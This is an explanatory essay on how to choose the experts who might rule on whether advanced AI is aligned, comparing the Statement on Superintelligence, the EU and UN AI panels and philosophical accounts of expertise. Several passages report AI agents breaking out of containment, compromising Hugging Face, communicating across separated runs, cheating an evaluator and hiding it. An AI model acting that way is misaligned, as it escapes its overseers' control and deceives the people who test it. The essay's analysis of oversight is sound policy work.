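# Who should count as an expert in a vote on whether advanced AI is aligned

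## What is being voted on, and why does it matter who votes?

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems act as people intend. Engineers train a modern AI model on large amounts of data, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and then test it to find out what it does. A model can therefore do well on every test and still act differently in a situation that nobody tried. The Persuasion essay *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* describes the aim more ambitiously, as "AIs that do what humanity wants", which adds a further difficulty because people want different things.

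In the United States, developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) still largely decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release. Several proposals would make that decision, or at least the decision to build far more powerful systems, depend on the agreement of experts. The experts would deliver an **alignment verdict**, a collective judgement on whether a given AI system, or systems built by a given method, will reliably act as intended. The **electorate** is the set of people whose votes count towards the verdict, and an **eligibility rule** sets the conditions for joining it. **Standing** is a recognised right to take part, whether by voting, being heard, or receiving a reasoned answer. A person can therefore have standing without belonging to the electorate, much as an expert witness takes part in a trial without sitting on the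 jury.

Most of the proposals refer to consensus rather than votes. But consensus is the share of some population that agrees, so reporting it requires deciding who belongs to that population. Anyone who claims that scientists broadly agree has applied an eligibility rule, whether or not they wrote one down.

### The consensus clause

The best-known proposal of this kind is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, released in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public firmly supports doing so. The preamble, reproduced in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform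 all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. More than 32,000 people signed within days. A later manifesto by a similar coalition repeats both conditions, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

Neither the Institute nor any prominent signatory appears to have published a rule for who counts towards the scientific consensus. There is none in the Statement or in the Institute's press release, by Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The release lists the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell alongside clergy, actors and a retired admiral. Presumably nobody would count the actors in the scientific half of the test. It is less obvious whether to count the physicist Frank Wilczek and the economist Daron Acemoğlu, two of the Nobel laureates on the list. A reasonable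 person could include both or neither.

The closest thing to an answer came from Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and the Institute's president, in a debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy. Shapira published the debate as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Tegmark compared superintelligence with drugs and aircraft, whose makers must satisfy "independent scientists who don't have a conflict of interest". A conflict of interest is a tie that may bias a person's judgement or may reasonably appear to. He later added that such experts must not have money on the line, "so they can't work for the companies". This eligibility rule excludes some people but gives little guidance on whom to include. Tegmark was also describing a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, not interpreting his own Statement. In the same debate, he claimed that most scientists who work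 on the problem have no idea how to control a superintelligence. That claim concerns a different population, since many of those scientists work for developers.

Tegmark said that the vagueness was deliberate. According to Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Tegmark pointed out that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". On this view, political will comes first and experts settle the wording afterwards. Some signatories read the Statement similarly. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, called it "not an actual detailed policy proposal". The podcast host Nathan Labenz, introducing the debate for The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, granted that turning it into effective policy will not be easy.

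This is a fair defence of a petition, but the analogy is weaker than it looks. A vague word in a child-labour ban leaves open what the ban covers, whereas the vague words in the Statement also leave open when the ban ends, and somebody would have to announce that it had. Ball told his critics that his worry was the "until proven safe" part, and that he would have stayed silent if the Statement had opposed superintelligence for ever. The condition might never be met if the electorate were large and included determined sceptics, which would make the ban permanent in practice, but the ban could lapse within a year if the electorate were small and friendly.

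Readers have filled this gap in different ways. *The perpetual technological cage*, written by a signatory, argues that superintelligence should be developed only under a "global consensus" because everyone will share the risks, which seems to treat the scientific condition as part of the public one. The Institute's poll has also been described in two ways. According to the press release, 64% of Americans want no superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. According to a comment on plex (2025), *Statement on Superintelligence*, the same 64% want to wait "until it is proven". Only the first version requires deciding who votes. Zvi, also a signatory, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, as opposed to reducing the risk to an acceptable level.

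Another option is to give the job to an existing institution. The position paper *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference, for the role and draws lessons from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The proposal does not assume that researchers will agree on everything, and it calls for debate and uncertainty to be prominent. The choice of host would still largely determine who is eligible, because a conference's community consists of the people who publish there and attend.

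Legislators have been no more exact than the Statement about who counts as an expert. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently, so that no verdict could lift the ban, and would pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had rules in place. In their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors promise advice from "the most knowledgeable scientists in our country" but don't explain how to identify them. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an advisory board "composed of AI experts". These advisers could have a lot to decide, because someone must judge which systems count as superintelligence. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*,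 includes any system that can match human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The bill is unlikely to pass, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

### Three questions inside one verdict

The question "is it safe?" combines three questions: what the tests show, what the results imply for systems that are stronger or used differently, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

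Suppose a model goes through 1,000 independent trials, each of which gives it an opportunity to disobey its operators, and it never does. This does not establish a failure rate of zero. A model that disobeyed 0.3% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of obeying in every trial (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05), so by the usual statistical convention the trials cannot rule out failure rates up to about 0.3%. At a million uses a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures daily. Competent testers may argue over whether the trials were independent, or whether the model could tell that it was being tested, but more testing can narrow these disputes.

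Judging what the clean record implies is harder. The next model will be more capable, and customers will give it tools, money and long unsupervised tasks that the trials never included. To say whether good behaviour will carry over, a voter needs some theory of why the current model behaved well. The problem is most extreme in the Statement, which calls for agreement that superintelligence *will be* built safely. Voters would have to judge a method for making something that does not yet exist. Ball objected that nobody can settle this by speculation, because "you have to build at least big parts of it" and study them under constraint. If he is right, people voting before it is built could only extrapolate from weaker systems. And if a ban left such building to one officially sanctioned group, as he expects, that group would produce most of the evidence everyone else voted on.

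Eminent researchers can agree on the facts and disagree about what they imply. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under testing had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Other developers also disclosed incidents. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that Hinton and Bengio signed an open letter that October calling for international oversight of how developers contain such systems. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, did not sign, and has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and not an existential risk. The letter concerned containment and did not judge whether AI is aligned. Still, an eligibility rule based on the highest honours in computer science would admit all three men without resolving their disagreement.

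The question of acceptable risk is different in kind. Tegmark gave the example of nuclear power, where he said the law requires a company to calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building. Engineers can do the calculation, but reactor physics doesn't determine the threshold. Somebody chose it, and the choice is arguably a value judgement. Tegmark would nevertheless give his independent experts this task too, since he has them weigh harms against benefits and decide whether a product is "a net positive for the American people". The Statement's scientists would also be voting on acceptable risk, even though its second condition appears to leave that to the public, because the word "safely" in the first condition presupposes that some level of risk is low enough.

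The debate shows how easily people can confuse an estimate of a risk with a judgment about whether that risk is acceptable. Shapira asked Ball and Tegmark how likely an extinction-scale catastrophe was without further regulation. Ball put it at about 0.01%, a figure he later said he had made up on the spot, according to Labenz. Tegmark said over 90%, and cited a paper he had written with MIT students in which a popular scheme for controlling superintelligence failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. Yet even a voter who accepted Ball's number could vote no, since 0.01% is a one in 10,000 chance of losing more or less everything. A "not safe" vote alone would not show whether the voter thought the risk was high or thought even a low risk was unacceptable.

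Ball offered a related thought experiment. He expected all nine Supreme Court justices to say no if asked whether a plausible near-future model was likely to take over the world. But he thought a panel of union representatives and other stakeholders might block the same model if asked whether it would be good for the economy or could eliminate jobs. Tegmark agreed that this was a real danger. Because the example changes both the question and the voters, it cannot show how much the choice of voters matters on its own.

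### One hundred opinions, counted four ways

This invented example keeps the question fixed to show how the choice of voters affects the result. One hundred people are candidates to vote on whether a new frontier model is safe. Of the 40 developer staff, 28 would vote "safe", as would 18 of the 30 academic machine-learning researchers, 5 of the 20 independent alignment researchers and 2 of the 10 critics from outside the field. All the developer staff have hands-on access, meaning they can test the model directly. So do 8 of the independent alignment researchers, 2 of whom would vote "safe".

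| Eligibility rule | Voters | Votes for "safe" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 100 | 53 | 53% |
| No developer staff | 60 | 25 | 42% |
| Independent alignment researchers only | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| Hands-on access required | 48 | 30 | 62.5% |

Only the eligibility rule changes from row to row; everyone's opinions stay the same. If a simple majority decides, the model passes when everyone votes or when voters need hands-on access, and fails under the other two rules. Few people would call 53% a broad consensus, though. With a two-thirds threshold, the model fails in every row. Of the four groups, only the developer staff would pass it if each group voted alone, with 70% in favor.

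The overall result in the table is an average of the rates at which the four groups vote "safe" (70%, 60%, 25% and 20%), weighted by each group's share of the electorate. An eligibility rule sets those shares and can exclude a group entirely. Hiring also affects them. If developers doubled their staff among the candidates to 80, with opinions split as before, the share for "safe" among all candidates would rise from 53% to 58% under the same rules. A rule that admits every qualified person therefore gives some influence over the result to whoever employs the most of them.

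We can't tell from this which row is right. Developer staff might be more confident than alignment researchers because they know the model better, or because their salaries depend on it. Or their views may have come first, with people who think the danger is slight choosing to build the systems and people who fear it choosing to study them. Real groups also don't vote as blocks. Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course.

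An eligibility rule can fail by admitting people who cannot judge the question or by excluding people who can. A rule that accepted any eminent scientist would risk giving unqualified people an equal vote. Tegmark's bar on company employees would keep out staff with a financial reason to say "safe", but it would also keep out people who can judge the question, such as Cerón Uribe and Scholz.

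## How do today's AI panels choose their members?

No official body yet votes on whether an AI system is aligned, let alone on whether anyone has solved alignment in general. The closest are two expert panels that began work in 2026. The European Commission appointed 60 people to a Scientific Panel that helps it enforce the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The United Nations General Assembly appointed 40 people to an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses research for governments. Unlike the Statement on Superintelligence, both panels have written rules on who can join, and those rules differ. The UN panel includes a researcher from Google DeepMind, but the EU panel's rules bar the company's researchers.

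| | EU Scientific Panel | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Size and term | 60 members, two years, renewable | 40 members, three years |
| Who appoints | The European Commission, after an open call | The General Assembly, from a list that the Secretary-General recommends after an open call |
| Proof of expertise | A PhD or equivalent experience, plus professional experience and "proven scientific impact" | "Outstanding expertise" in AI and related fields, with no required degree or publications |
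| Ties to developers | No job or contract with an AI provider during the term; public declaration of interests, mostly covering five years | Developers' employees may serve; members must disclose conflicts of interest, but not necessarily to the public |
| Quotas | One to three nationals of each EU and associated country, if qualified; at least four-fifths of members from those countries; gender balance where possible | At most two members with the same nationality or affiliation; no UN employees; balance of geography and gender |
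| Powers | A majority can send a formal alert about a model; a third can back a request for company information | Publishes assessments that do not prescribe policy |

### The EU panel

The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required applicants to have a PhD in a relevant area or equivalent experience. They also needed professional experience and a proven scientific impact on either AI research or the study of AI's effects, so a lawyer or an economist who studies how AI affects society could qualify. The Commission set no minimum number of papers or citations, which left the people reviewing applications a good deal of discretion.

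Applicants also had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas. One of these, which the Commission calls emergent systemic risks, includes misalignment, deceptive behaviour and loss of control. Others include cyberattacks, the security of developers' own systems, and measuring the computing power used in training. An expert on measuring computing power could therefore join without having worked on alignment. That is sensible for a panel that advises on a whole law. But if the Commission asked this panel whether a model was aligned, all 60 members would have an equal vote, even though only some of them had applied as experts in that area.

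The rule on ties to AI companies is close to Tegmark's suggestion that the experts "can't work for the companies". Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which created the panel, a member may not be an employee of an AI provider, or have a contract with one, "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". A provider is, roughly, anyone who develops AI and puts it on the market, so the rule covers a start-up that sells software to hospitals as well as OpenAI. The call for applications omits the qualification about independence. Read literally, it would exclude anyone who pays for ChatGPT, since a subscription is a contract with a provider, though the Commission presumably doesn't intend this. It is harder to tell whether a researcher at an organisation that tests models for developers is eligible. The wording arguably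 allows it, since the organisation has the contract and the researcher may not.

The Commission deals with looser ties through disclosure. Applicants had to declare jobs, consultancies and advisory posts from the past five years with any body that has an interest in the panel's field. They also had to declare research funding to themselves or their institution, current investments above a threshold, and relevant circumstances of close family members. The Commission rejects incomplete forms and must publish its appointees' declarations. Former employees of developers remain eligible under these rules. Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti* lists Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, as a member.

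The Commission must also appoint one to three nationals of each of 30 countries (the 27 EU members, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). It may depart from this if a country has no qualified applicant or if the panel would otherwise lack important expertise. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of these countries, which leaves at most 12 of the 60 seats for everyone else, including Americans, Britons and Canadians. A German who works in California still counts as a German, but many of the people who have worked closely with frontier models must compete for those 12 seats.

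In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) argued that the quotas would weaken the panel. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, wrote that national governments had pressed the Commission to include them. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could supply an expert on such a young field, and urged the Commission to use the exceptions. He wanted specialists in advanced AI, including people outside the companies who test their models and researchers in their twenties and thirties. He thought earlier European expert groups had too many generalists.

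Zenner wrote this about eight months before the Commission announced its choices. It eventually appointed several of the specialists he had in mind, including Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for deceptive behaviour, and his colleague Charlotte Stix. The quotas may still have done harm. Hundreds of people applied, and an outsider would need the Commission's ranking of all of them to know whom the quotas kept out. Any harm could also vary by subject. Good lawyers and cybersecurity researchers work all over Europe, but people who have spent years on alignment are fewer and live in fewer places, so a cap of three per country is more likely to exclude some of them.

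The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning that a general-purpose model may pose a serious risk across the Union. The alert goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. It needs a simple majority of all 60 members, or 31 votes, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. The Commission justified the threshold by the possible consequences for the company concerned. Once an alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to process it and may close it without taking measures.

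This arrangement and the Statement on Superintelligence treat a divided electorate in opposite ways. Suppose 30 of the 60 members think a model is dangerous. They cannot issue an alert, and the model can stay on the market unless the AI Office acts by itself. If a ban lasted until the same 60 people broadly agreed that the model was safe, those 30 could keep it in place. The regulation also has no procedure for declaring a model safe. If the panel says nothing about a model, its members may think it is aligned, disagree with each other, or not have looked.

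Members may also vote without having seen the evidence. If a third of the members agree, the rapporteur (the member in charge of a task) can ask for a company's documents. The AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and it can refuse access if it foresees a risk to confidentiality. Only the rapporteur and the (normally two) contributors to the task may read the documents. If an alert depended on them, as many as 57 members could be relying on three colleagues' account of the documents when they vote.

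So far, the panel has asked more questions than it has made judgments. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on recent incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission's page on the panel. Its members then contributed to the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked both companies to list every instance in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether the EU was affected and what they had since changed in their safety practices. When the members first met in person, on 23 November, they were still deciding the scope of their work on loss of control and other risks. The Commission's account does not mention a qualified alert.

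Companies can still take part. In June 2026 the Commission also appointed an Advisory Forum with members from industry, academia and civil society, as The Brussels Times reported. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Forum has since elected two co-chairs, one to represent commercial views and the other non-commercial views. The Scientific Panel can also hold hearings with outsiders if at least three of its members want one, so a developer's engineer who cannot join the panel can still give it evidence at a hearing. This is **voice without vote**, a role in which someone gives evidence and argues but does not count in the verdict.

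### The UN panel

The UN had a larger pool of candidates and looser criteria. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 seats, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325, 2025) required the Secretary-General to choose people for their outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, with an interdisciplinary perspective and a balance of geography and gender. He also had to give "due consideration" to government nominees. The relevant fields ranged from machine learning and AI safety to health, climate and ethics, according to CADE's *Launch of open call for Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*.

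These criteria could hardly have eliminated more than a fraction of the 2,600, so most of the selection must have depended on the reviewers' judgement. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, the reviewers came from three UN bodies: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies.

The result is a varied group of 19 women and 21 men. Most are computer scientists, but the members also include a philosopher of technology, a physicist who measures space radiation, an expert on children's rights online, and the journalist Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the panel with Yoshua Bengio. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* gives a biography of two or three sentences for each member. Only one of the 40 biographies mentions alignment, that of Maximilian Nickel, a research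 director at Meta. This count surely understates what the members know, since the biographies are so short and Bengio's leaves out most of his work on AI safety. Nickel's case is still awkward for anyone designing an eligibility rule, because the EU would have had to turn him down for working for a developer.

Like Nickel, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce work for large American technology companies. Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, doubts that the panel can stay free of industry influence when four of its 40 members have their main jobs at such companies. Depending on how one reads "provider", the EU's rule might also exclude Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops its own AI models; Román Orús, who co-founded the company Multiverse Computing; and Leslie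 Teo, who leads the development of an open-source language model at AI Singapore. All of them serve in a personal capacity rather than as representatives of their employers, but people dispute whether members can really separate the two roles.

The UN's limit of two members per affiliation prevents developers from gaining influence by hiring, as they did in the invented electorate of 100 people. If the 40 developer staff in that example worked for four companies, at most eight of them could join, even if the companies doubled their staff. But the rule doesn't stop a company from funding researchers elsewhere, since a professor with a grant from Google is still affiliated with her university.

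The General Assembly relies on disclosure to deal with conflicts of interest. Under a draft from the United Nations (2025), it would only have encouraged candidates to disclose their "actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest". The final resolution requires them to disclose all conflicts of interest, and to keep doing so after their appointment, but it omits the words "potential and perceived", so candidates have more room to decide that an interest isn't a conflict. The resolution also doesn't require anyone to publish the disclosures. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complained in July that the panel's first report named its funders but included no declarations of members' interests. By contrast, declarations by members of the EU's panel must go on a public website.

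The General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. According to Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*, the American delegate Lauren Lovelace called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and criticised "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen its members. The first objection would apply to any UN panel, however the UN chose its members. The second has some merit, because the published criteria cannot explain why these 40 people were chosen over some 2,560 others. Ukraine abstained over Neznamov. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* describes its concern as a potential conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated.

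The limit on nationality may matter more to an alignment verdict than either complaint. The United States is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and its two members are Vipin Kumar, who works on AI for scientific discovery, and Martha Palmer, who works on computational linguistics. China also has two members. Sharing out seats this way is reasonable for a body that must speak to 193 governments, but it would be an odd way to find the people who know most about whether a particular American model is safe.

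The resolution also leaves out the voting rules. Oweke, who had earlier represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. The AI panel's chairs therefore had to devise their own procedures, whereas member states decide those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026), the panel has a mandate to document both scientific consensus and disagreements, but the resolution does not define consensus. Tucker and colleagues write that the report notes only that "no member endorses every point". That would be true whether each of the 40 members disliked only a single minor sentence or 19 of them also rejected the main conclusion. Tucker and colleagues asked the panel to publish its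 threshold for consensus and to explain how it treats minority views.

### The brief on loss of control

On 21 September 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, probably the nearest thing so far to an alignment verdict by an official body. It examines the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and summarises what happened between May and July. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) got around network restrictions while OpenAI was training and testing their hacking skills. They communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps.

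The panel classified this as misalignment, not ordinary error. Ordinary errors come from ignorance or misunderstanding, and more competent systems make fewer of them. Greater competence can make misalignment worse, because a misaligned system works consistently towards a goal that conflicts with what its user wants. According to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the panel concluded that this particular group of agents "collectively pursued a goal that developers had not assigned", namely cheating on the evaluation.

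The panel also went some way towards judging a method. In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The panel said only that this can happen. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen, and it made no recommendations. It answered one of the three questions that "is it safe?" combines, which is what the evidence shows. It commented on what this implies for stronger systems, but did not address whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

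It also allowed for LeCun's view that the incidents mainly reflect bad engineering. The press release's "default interpretation" is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, but it then describes the problem with training as the more serious concern. Most of the panel may hold both views, or the text may be a compromise between members who each hold one. The release quotes two members, Bengio and the software researcher Qinghua Lu, and does not report how many of the 40 agreed with each part.

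The panel's evidence and review were also limited. It relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, wider research, and an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. It issued the brief as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke had pointed out in June that the panel's short briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. These limits result from publishing about two months after the incident became public, whereas the climate panel takes six or seven years over a full assessment. An electorate that had to judge each new frontier model would face the same time pressure, because developers release models every few months.

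A panel that can write this brief can't necessarily certify a model as aligned. One well-documented failure shows that a system doesn't reliably act as intended, and people with very different theories of AI can agree that the failure happened. To certify a model as aligned, they would need to share a theory of why it behaves well, and a philosopher, a linguist and a Meta researcher may agree on little about that.

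### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which is older than both panels and reviews research on the risks of general-purpose AI. Governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) nominate the members of its Expert Advisory Panel. These advisers comment on the text, but a group of researchers led by Bengio writes it. A government's nomination is therefore enough to let someone comment, whatever they have published, but it doesn't give them control over the conclusions.

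The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists contributors from universities, think tanks and organisations that test models, and describes one, Girish Sastry, only as "Independent". The rules for handling disagreement are more explicit than the UN panel's. According to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the authors should acknowledge where and why experts disagree, work towards a consensus, and may note dissenting views if differences remain. Noting dissent lets readers see a minority's argument, which a bare vote of 31 to 29 would not. But applying a law that depends on a verdict requires knowing which side won.

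The three bodies also share people. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel, while Stix contributed to the Safety Report and sits on the EU panel. Bengio has only one of the 60 votes on the EU panel, but as a chair of the other two bodies he can shape what they discuss and how they word their conclusions. If all three bodies declared the same model unsafe, those would not be three independent opinions, because they would come from some of the same experts, reading much of the same evidence from the same few companies.

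## Can anyone be an expert on alignment yet?

All three bodies assume that some people judge AI better than others. This is plainly true for much of their work. Someone with ten years in computer security, for example, knows more about cyberattacks than almost anyone else. It is less clear that anybody is good at judging whether an AI system is aligned, especially one that nobody has built. If nobody is, even a careful eligibility rule can only select the people who most resemble experts.

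### What an expert has to know

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defines an expert as someone who holds many true beliefs about a field and has the skill to answer new questions in it. An expert must know more than the vast majority of people, but must also meet a minimum standard. If nearly everyone is badly wrong about a subject, a person who makes slightly fewer mistakes is still not an expert. In a field as young as alignment, someone could know more than almost anyone else and still not meet that minimum.

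Goldman also allows a weaker sense of "expert", based on a distinction between a field's primary and secondary questions. A primary question in alignment would be whether a given training method produces systems that keep behaving as intended as they become more capable. The secondary questions are what evidence exists and what prominent researchers think of it. A strong expert can answer both kinds of question, and a weak expert only the secondary ones. Two researchers who have read everything and reach opposite conclusions about a training method could both be weak experts, but at most one of them could be a strong expert on it. A good written exam could identify alignment's weak experts, but it couldn't yet identify the strong ones, because nobody has confirmed answers to the primary questions to grade it against.

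The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans draw a different distinction. **Contributory expertise** is the ability to do a field's work, and **interactional expertise** is the ability to understand and discuss that work without being able to do it. A researcher who designs tests for deception in AI models has contributory expertise. A civil servant who has worked beside such researchers for years may have interactional expertise. She could follow a dispute about whether a model had detected that it was being tested, and question the weak point in an argument, but she could not build the test. Collins and Evans use the distinction partly to argue about where public participation in technical decisions should stop. In alignment, the first difficulty is saying what the work consists of. Many people can train a model, test it or study its internals, but nobody has contributory expertise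 in making a superintelligence safe, because nobody has done it.

### How an outsider could choose

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice could use to decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other ratings by people who know the field, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. A minister deciding who should vote on whether an AI is aligned would have the same five kinds of evidence.

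Arguments give a novice limited help because she can rarely check their premises. But she can see whether the experts answer each other's objections, and one who answers every objection probably knows more than one who keeps leaving them unanswered. Goldman warns that speed and fluency are much weaker signs, since coaching can also produce them. A viewer of the debate between Tegmark and Ball could count the objections each man answered, but most viewers could not check the calculation behind Tegmark's 92% failure rate.

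Agreement among experts adds evidence only if their opinions are at least partly independent. Call two experts X and Y, and let H be the hypothesis that a model is aligned. If both say that it is, a novice who follows the rules of probability should multiply her odds on H by:

[P(X says so | H) ÷ P(X says so | not H)] × [P(Y says so | X says so, H) ÷ P(Y says so | X says so, not H)]

If Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second bracket equals 1 and Y's opinion adds nothing. Suppose each expert would call 80% of aligned models aligned, but would also call 40% of misaligned models aligned. Starting from even odds, one favourable opinion raises the probability that the model is aligned to 67%. Ten independent favourable opinions raise it above 99.9%. If nine of the ten experts repeat the first one's opinion, the probability stays at 67%.

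Real experts on a frontier model fall somewhere in between. Many rely on the same tests by the same developer, so a flaw in the tests could mislead all of them. But as Goldman points out, a colleague who looks for errors in the reasoning and still agrees provides some extra evidence. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, notes a more basic problem with counting experts. The novice can't count the experts on each side until she has worked out who they are, which is what an eligibility rule has to settle.

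Credentials also depend on agreement. When a university awards a doctorate, it certifies that the student has mastered what established people in the field consider fundamental. In alignment, those people would first have to agree on what is fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning shows that someone can do research on how models learn. That is relevant to an alignment verdict, but it doesn't show that they can predict how a model will behave in a situation nobody has tested.

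A novice can often find out about an expert's interests more easily. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He is more worried about biases that a whole field shares, because a novice cannot detect them by comparing its members. For example, researchers may exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders to attract funding. In alignment, such pressures could work in both directions. Developers' staff benefit if people believe the problem is under control, while independent alignment researchers might lose their grants if everyone believed it was solved.

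Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of expertise, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. Few people can say now whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but everyone there will know when the day comes. Alignment has a few cases like this. Researchers who warned years ago that models might learn to cheat on their tests can now point to the agents that broke into Hugging Face. They deserve credit for this, but somebody who predicted trouble from every model would have been right about those agents too. A more informative record would also include models that the researcher correctly expected to behave well.

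Goldman thinks a few proven experts could vouch for their students and colleagues, who could then vouch for others, but alignment has no proven experts to start with.

### A field without settled methods

Alignment researchers describe themselves as still looking for methods. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and found them divided. Seven thought that the first human-level AI would resemble the language models of the time, with some changes, while four expected something quite different. Seven accepted to some degree the scenario in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly disagreed with it. When McLean asked how their community might prevent a disaster, they talked most about technical solutions that researchers might come up with, spreading a safety mindset, regulation, and helping to build a fundamental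 science of AI, which suggests that they did not yet have a reliable method.

Some of them also criticized the field's thinking, with different people stressing too much theoretical argument, too much insularity or too little independent thought. One interviewee, Daniel Filan, recalled that when the Go-playing program AlphaGo was the exciting breakthrough, many people expected the first generally intelligent system to look like it. He wondered whether people were now making the same mistake with language models. If he is right, many researchers may agree about the future only because they are reacting to the same recent success.

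McLean warns readers not to take the numbers too seriously. The interviews did not cover every topic with every person, and nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a historically influential organisation in the field. Everyone interviewed already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so the sample included no sceptics such as LeCun. That probably makes the field look more united than it is, but McLean also deliberately sought people with diverse opinions, which would make it look more divided.

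The interviews are also old, from when GPT-4 was a leading model. But more recent events have not produced agreement. After the Hugging Face incident, LeCun still disagreed with Hinton and Bengio about what such failures mean, and the UN panel's brief did not rule out either view.

One camp may still consist of strong experts in Goldman's sense, but an outsider would have trouble telling which one.

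### What experience can teach

Years of work in a field do not always make people better at judging it. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein had studied how fire commanders make good decisions under time pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people can develop skilled intuition only if their environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and they have had enough opportunity to learn them. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care detect life-threatening infections before the blood tests come back positive, because the infections have early signs and the nurses have seen many sick infants. Stock traders have a worse environment, since a stock's price will already reflect any reliable public clue to its future.

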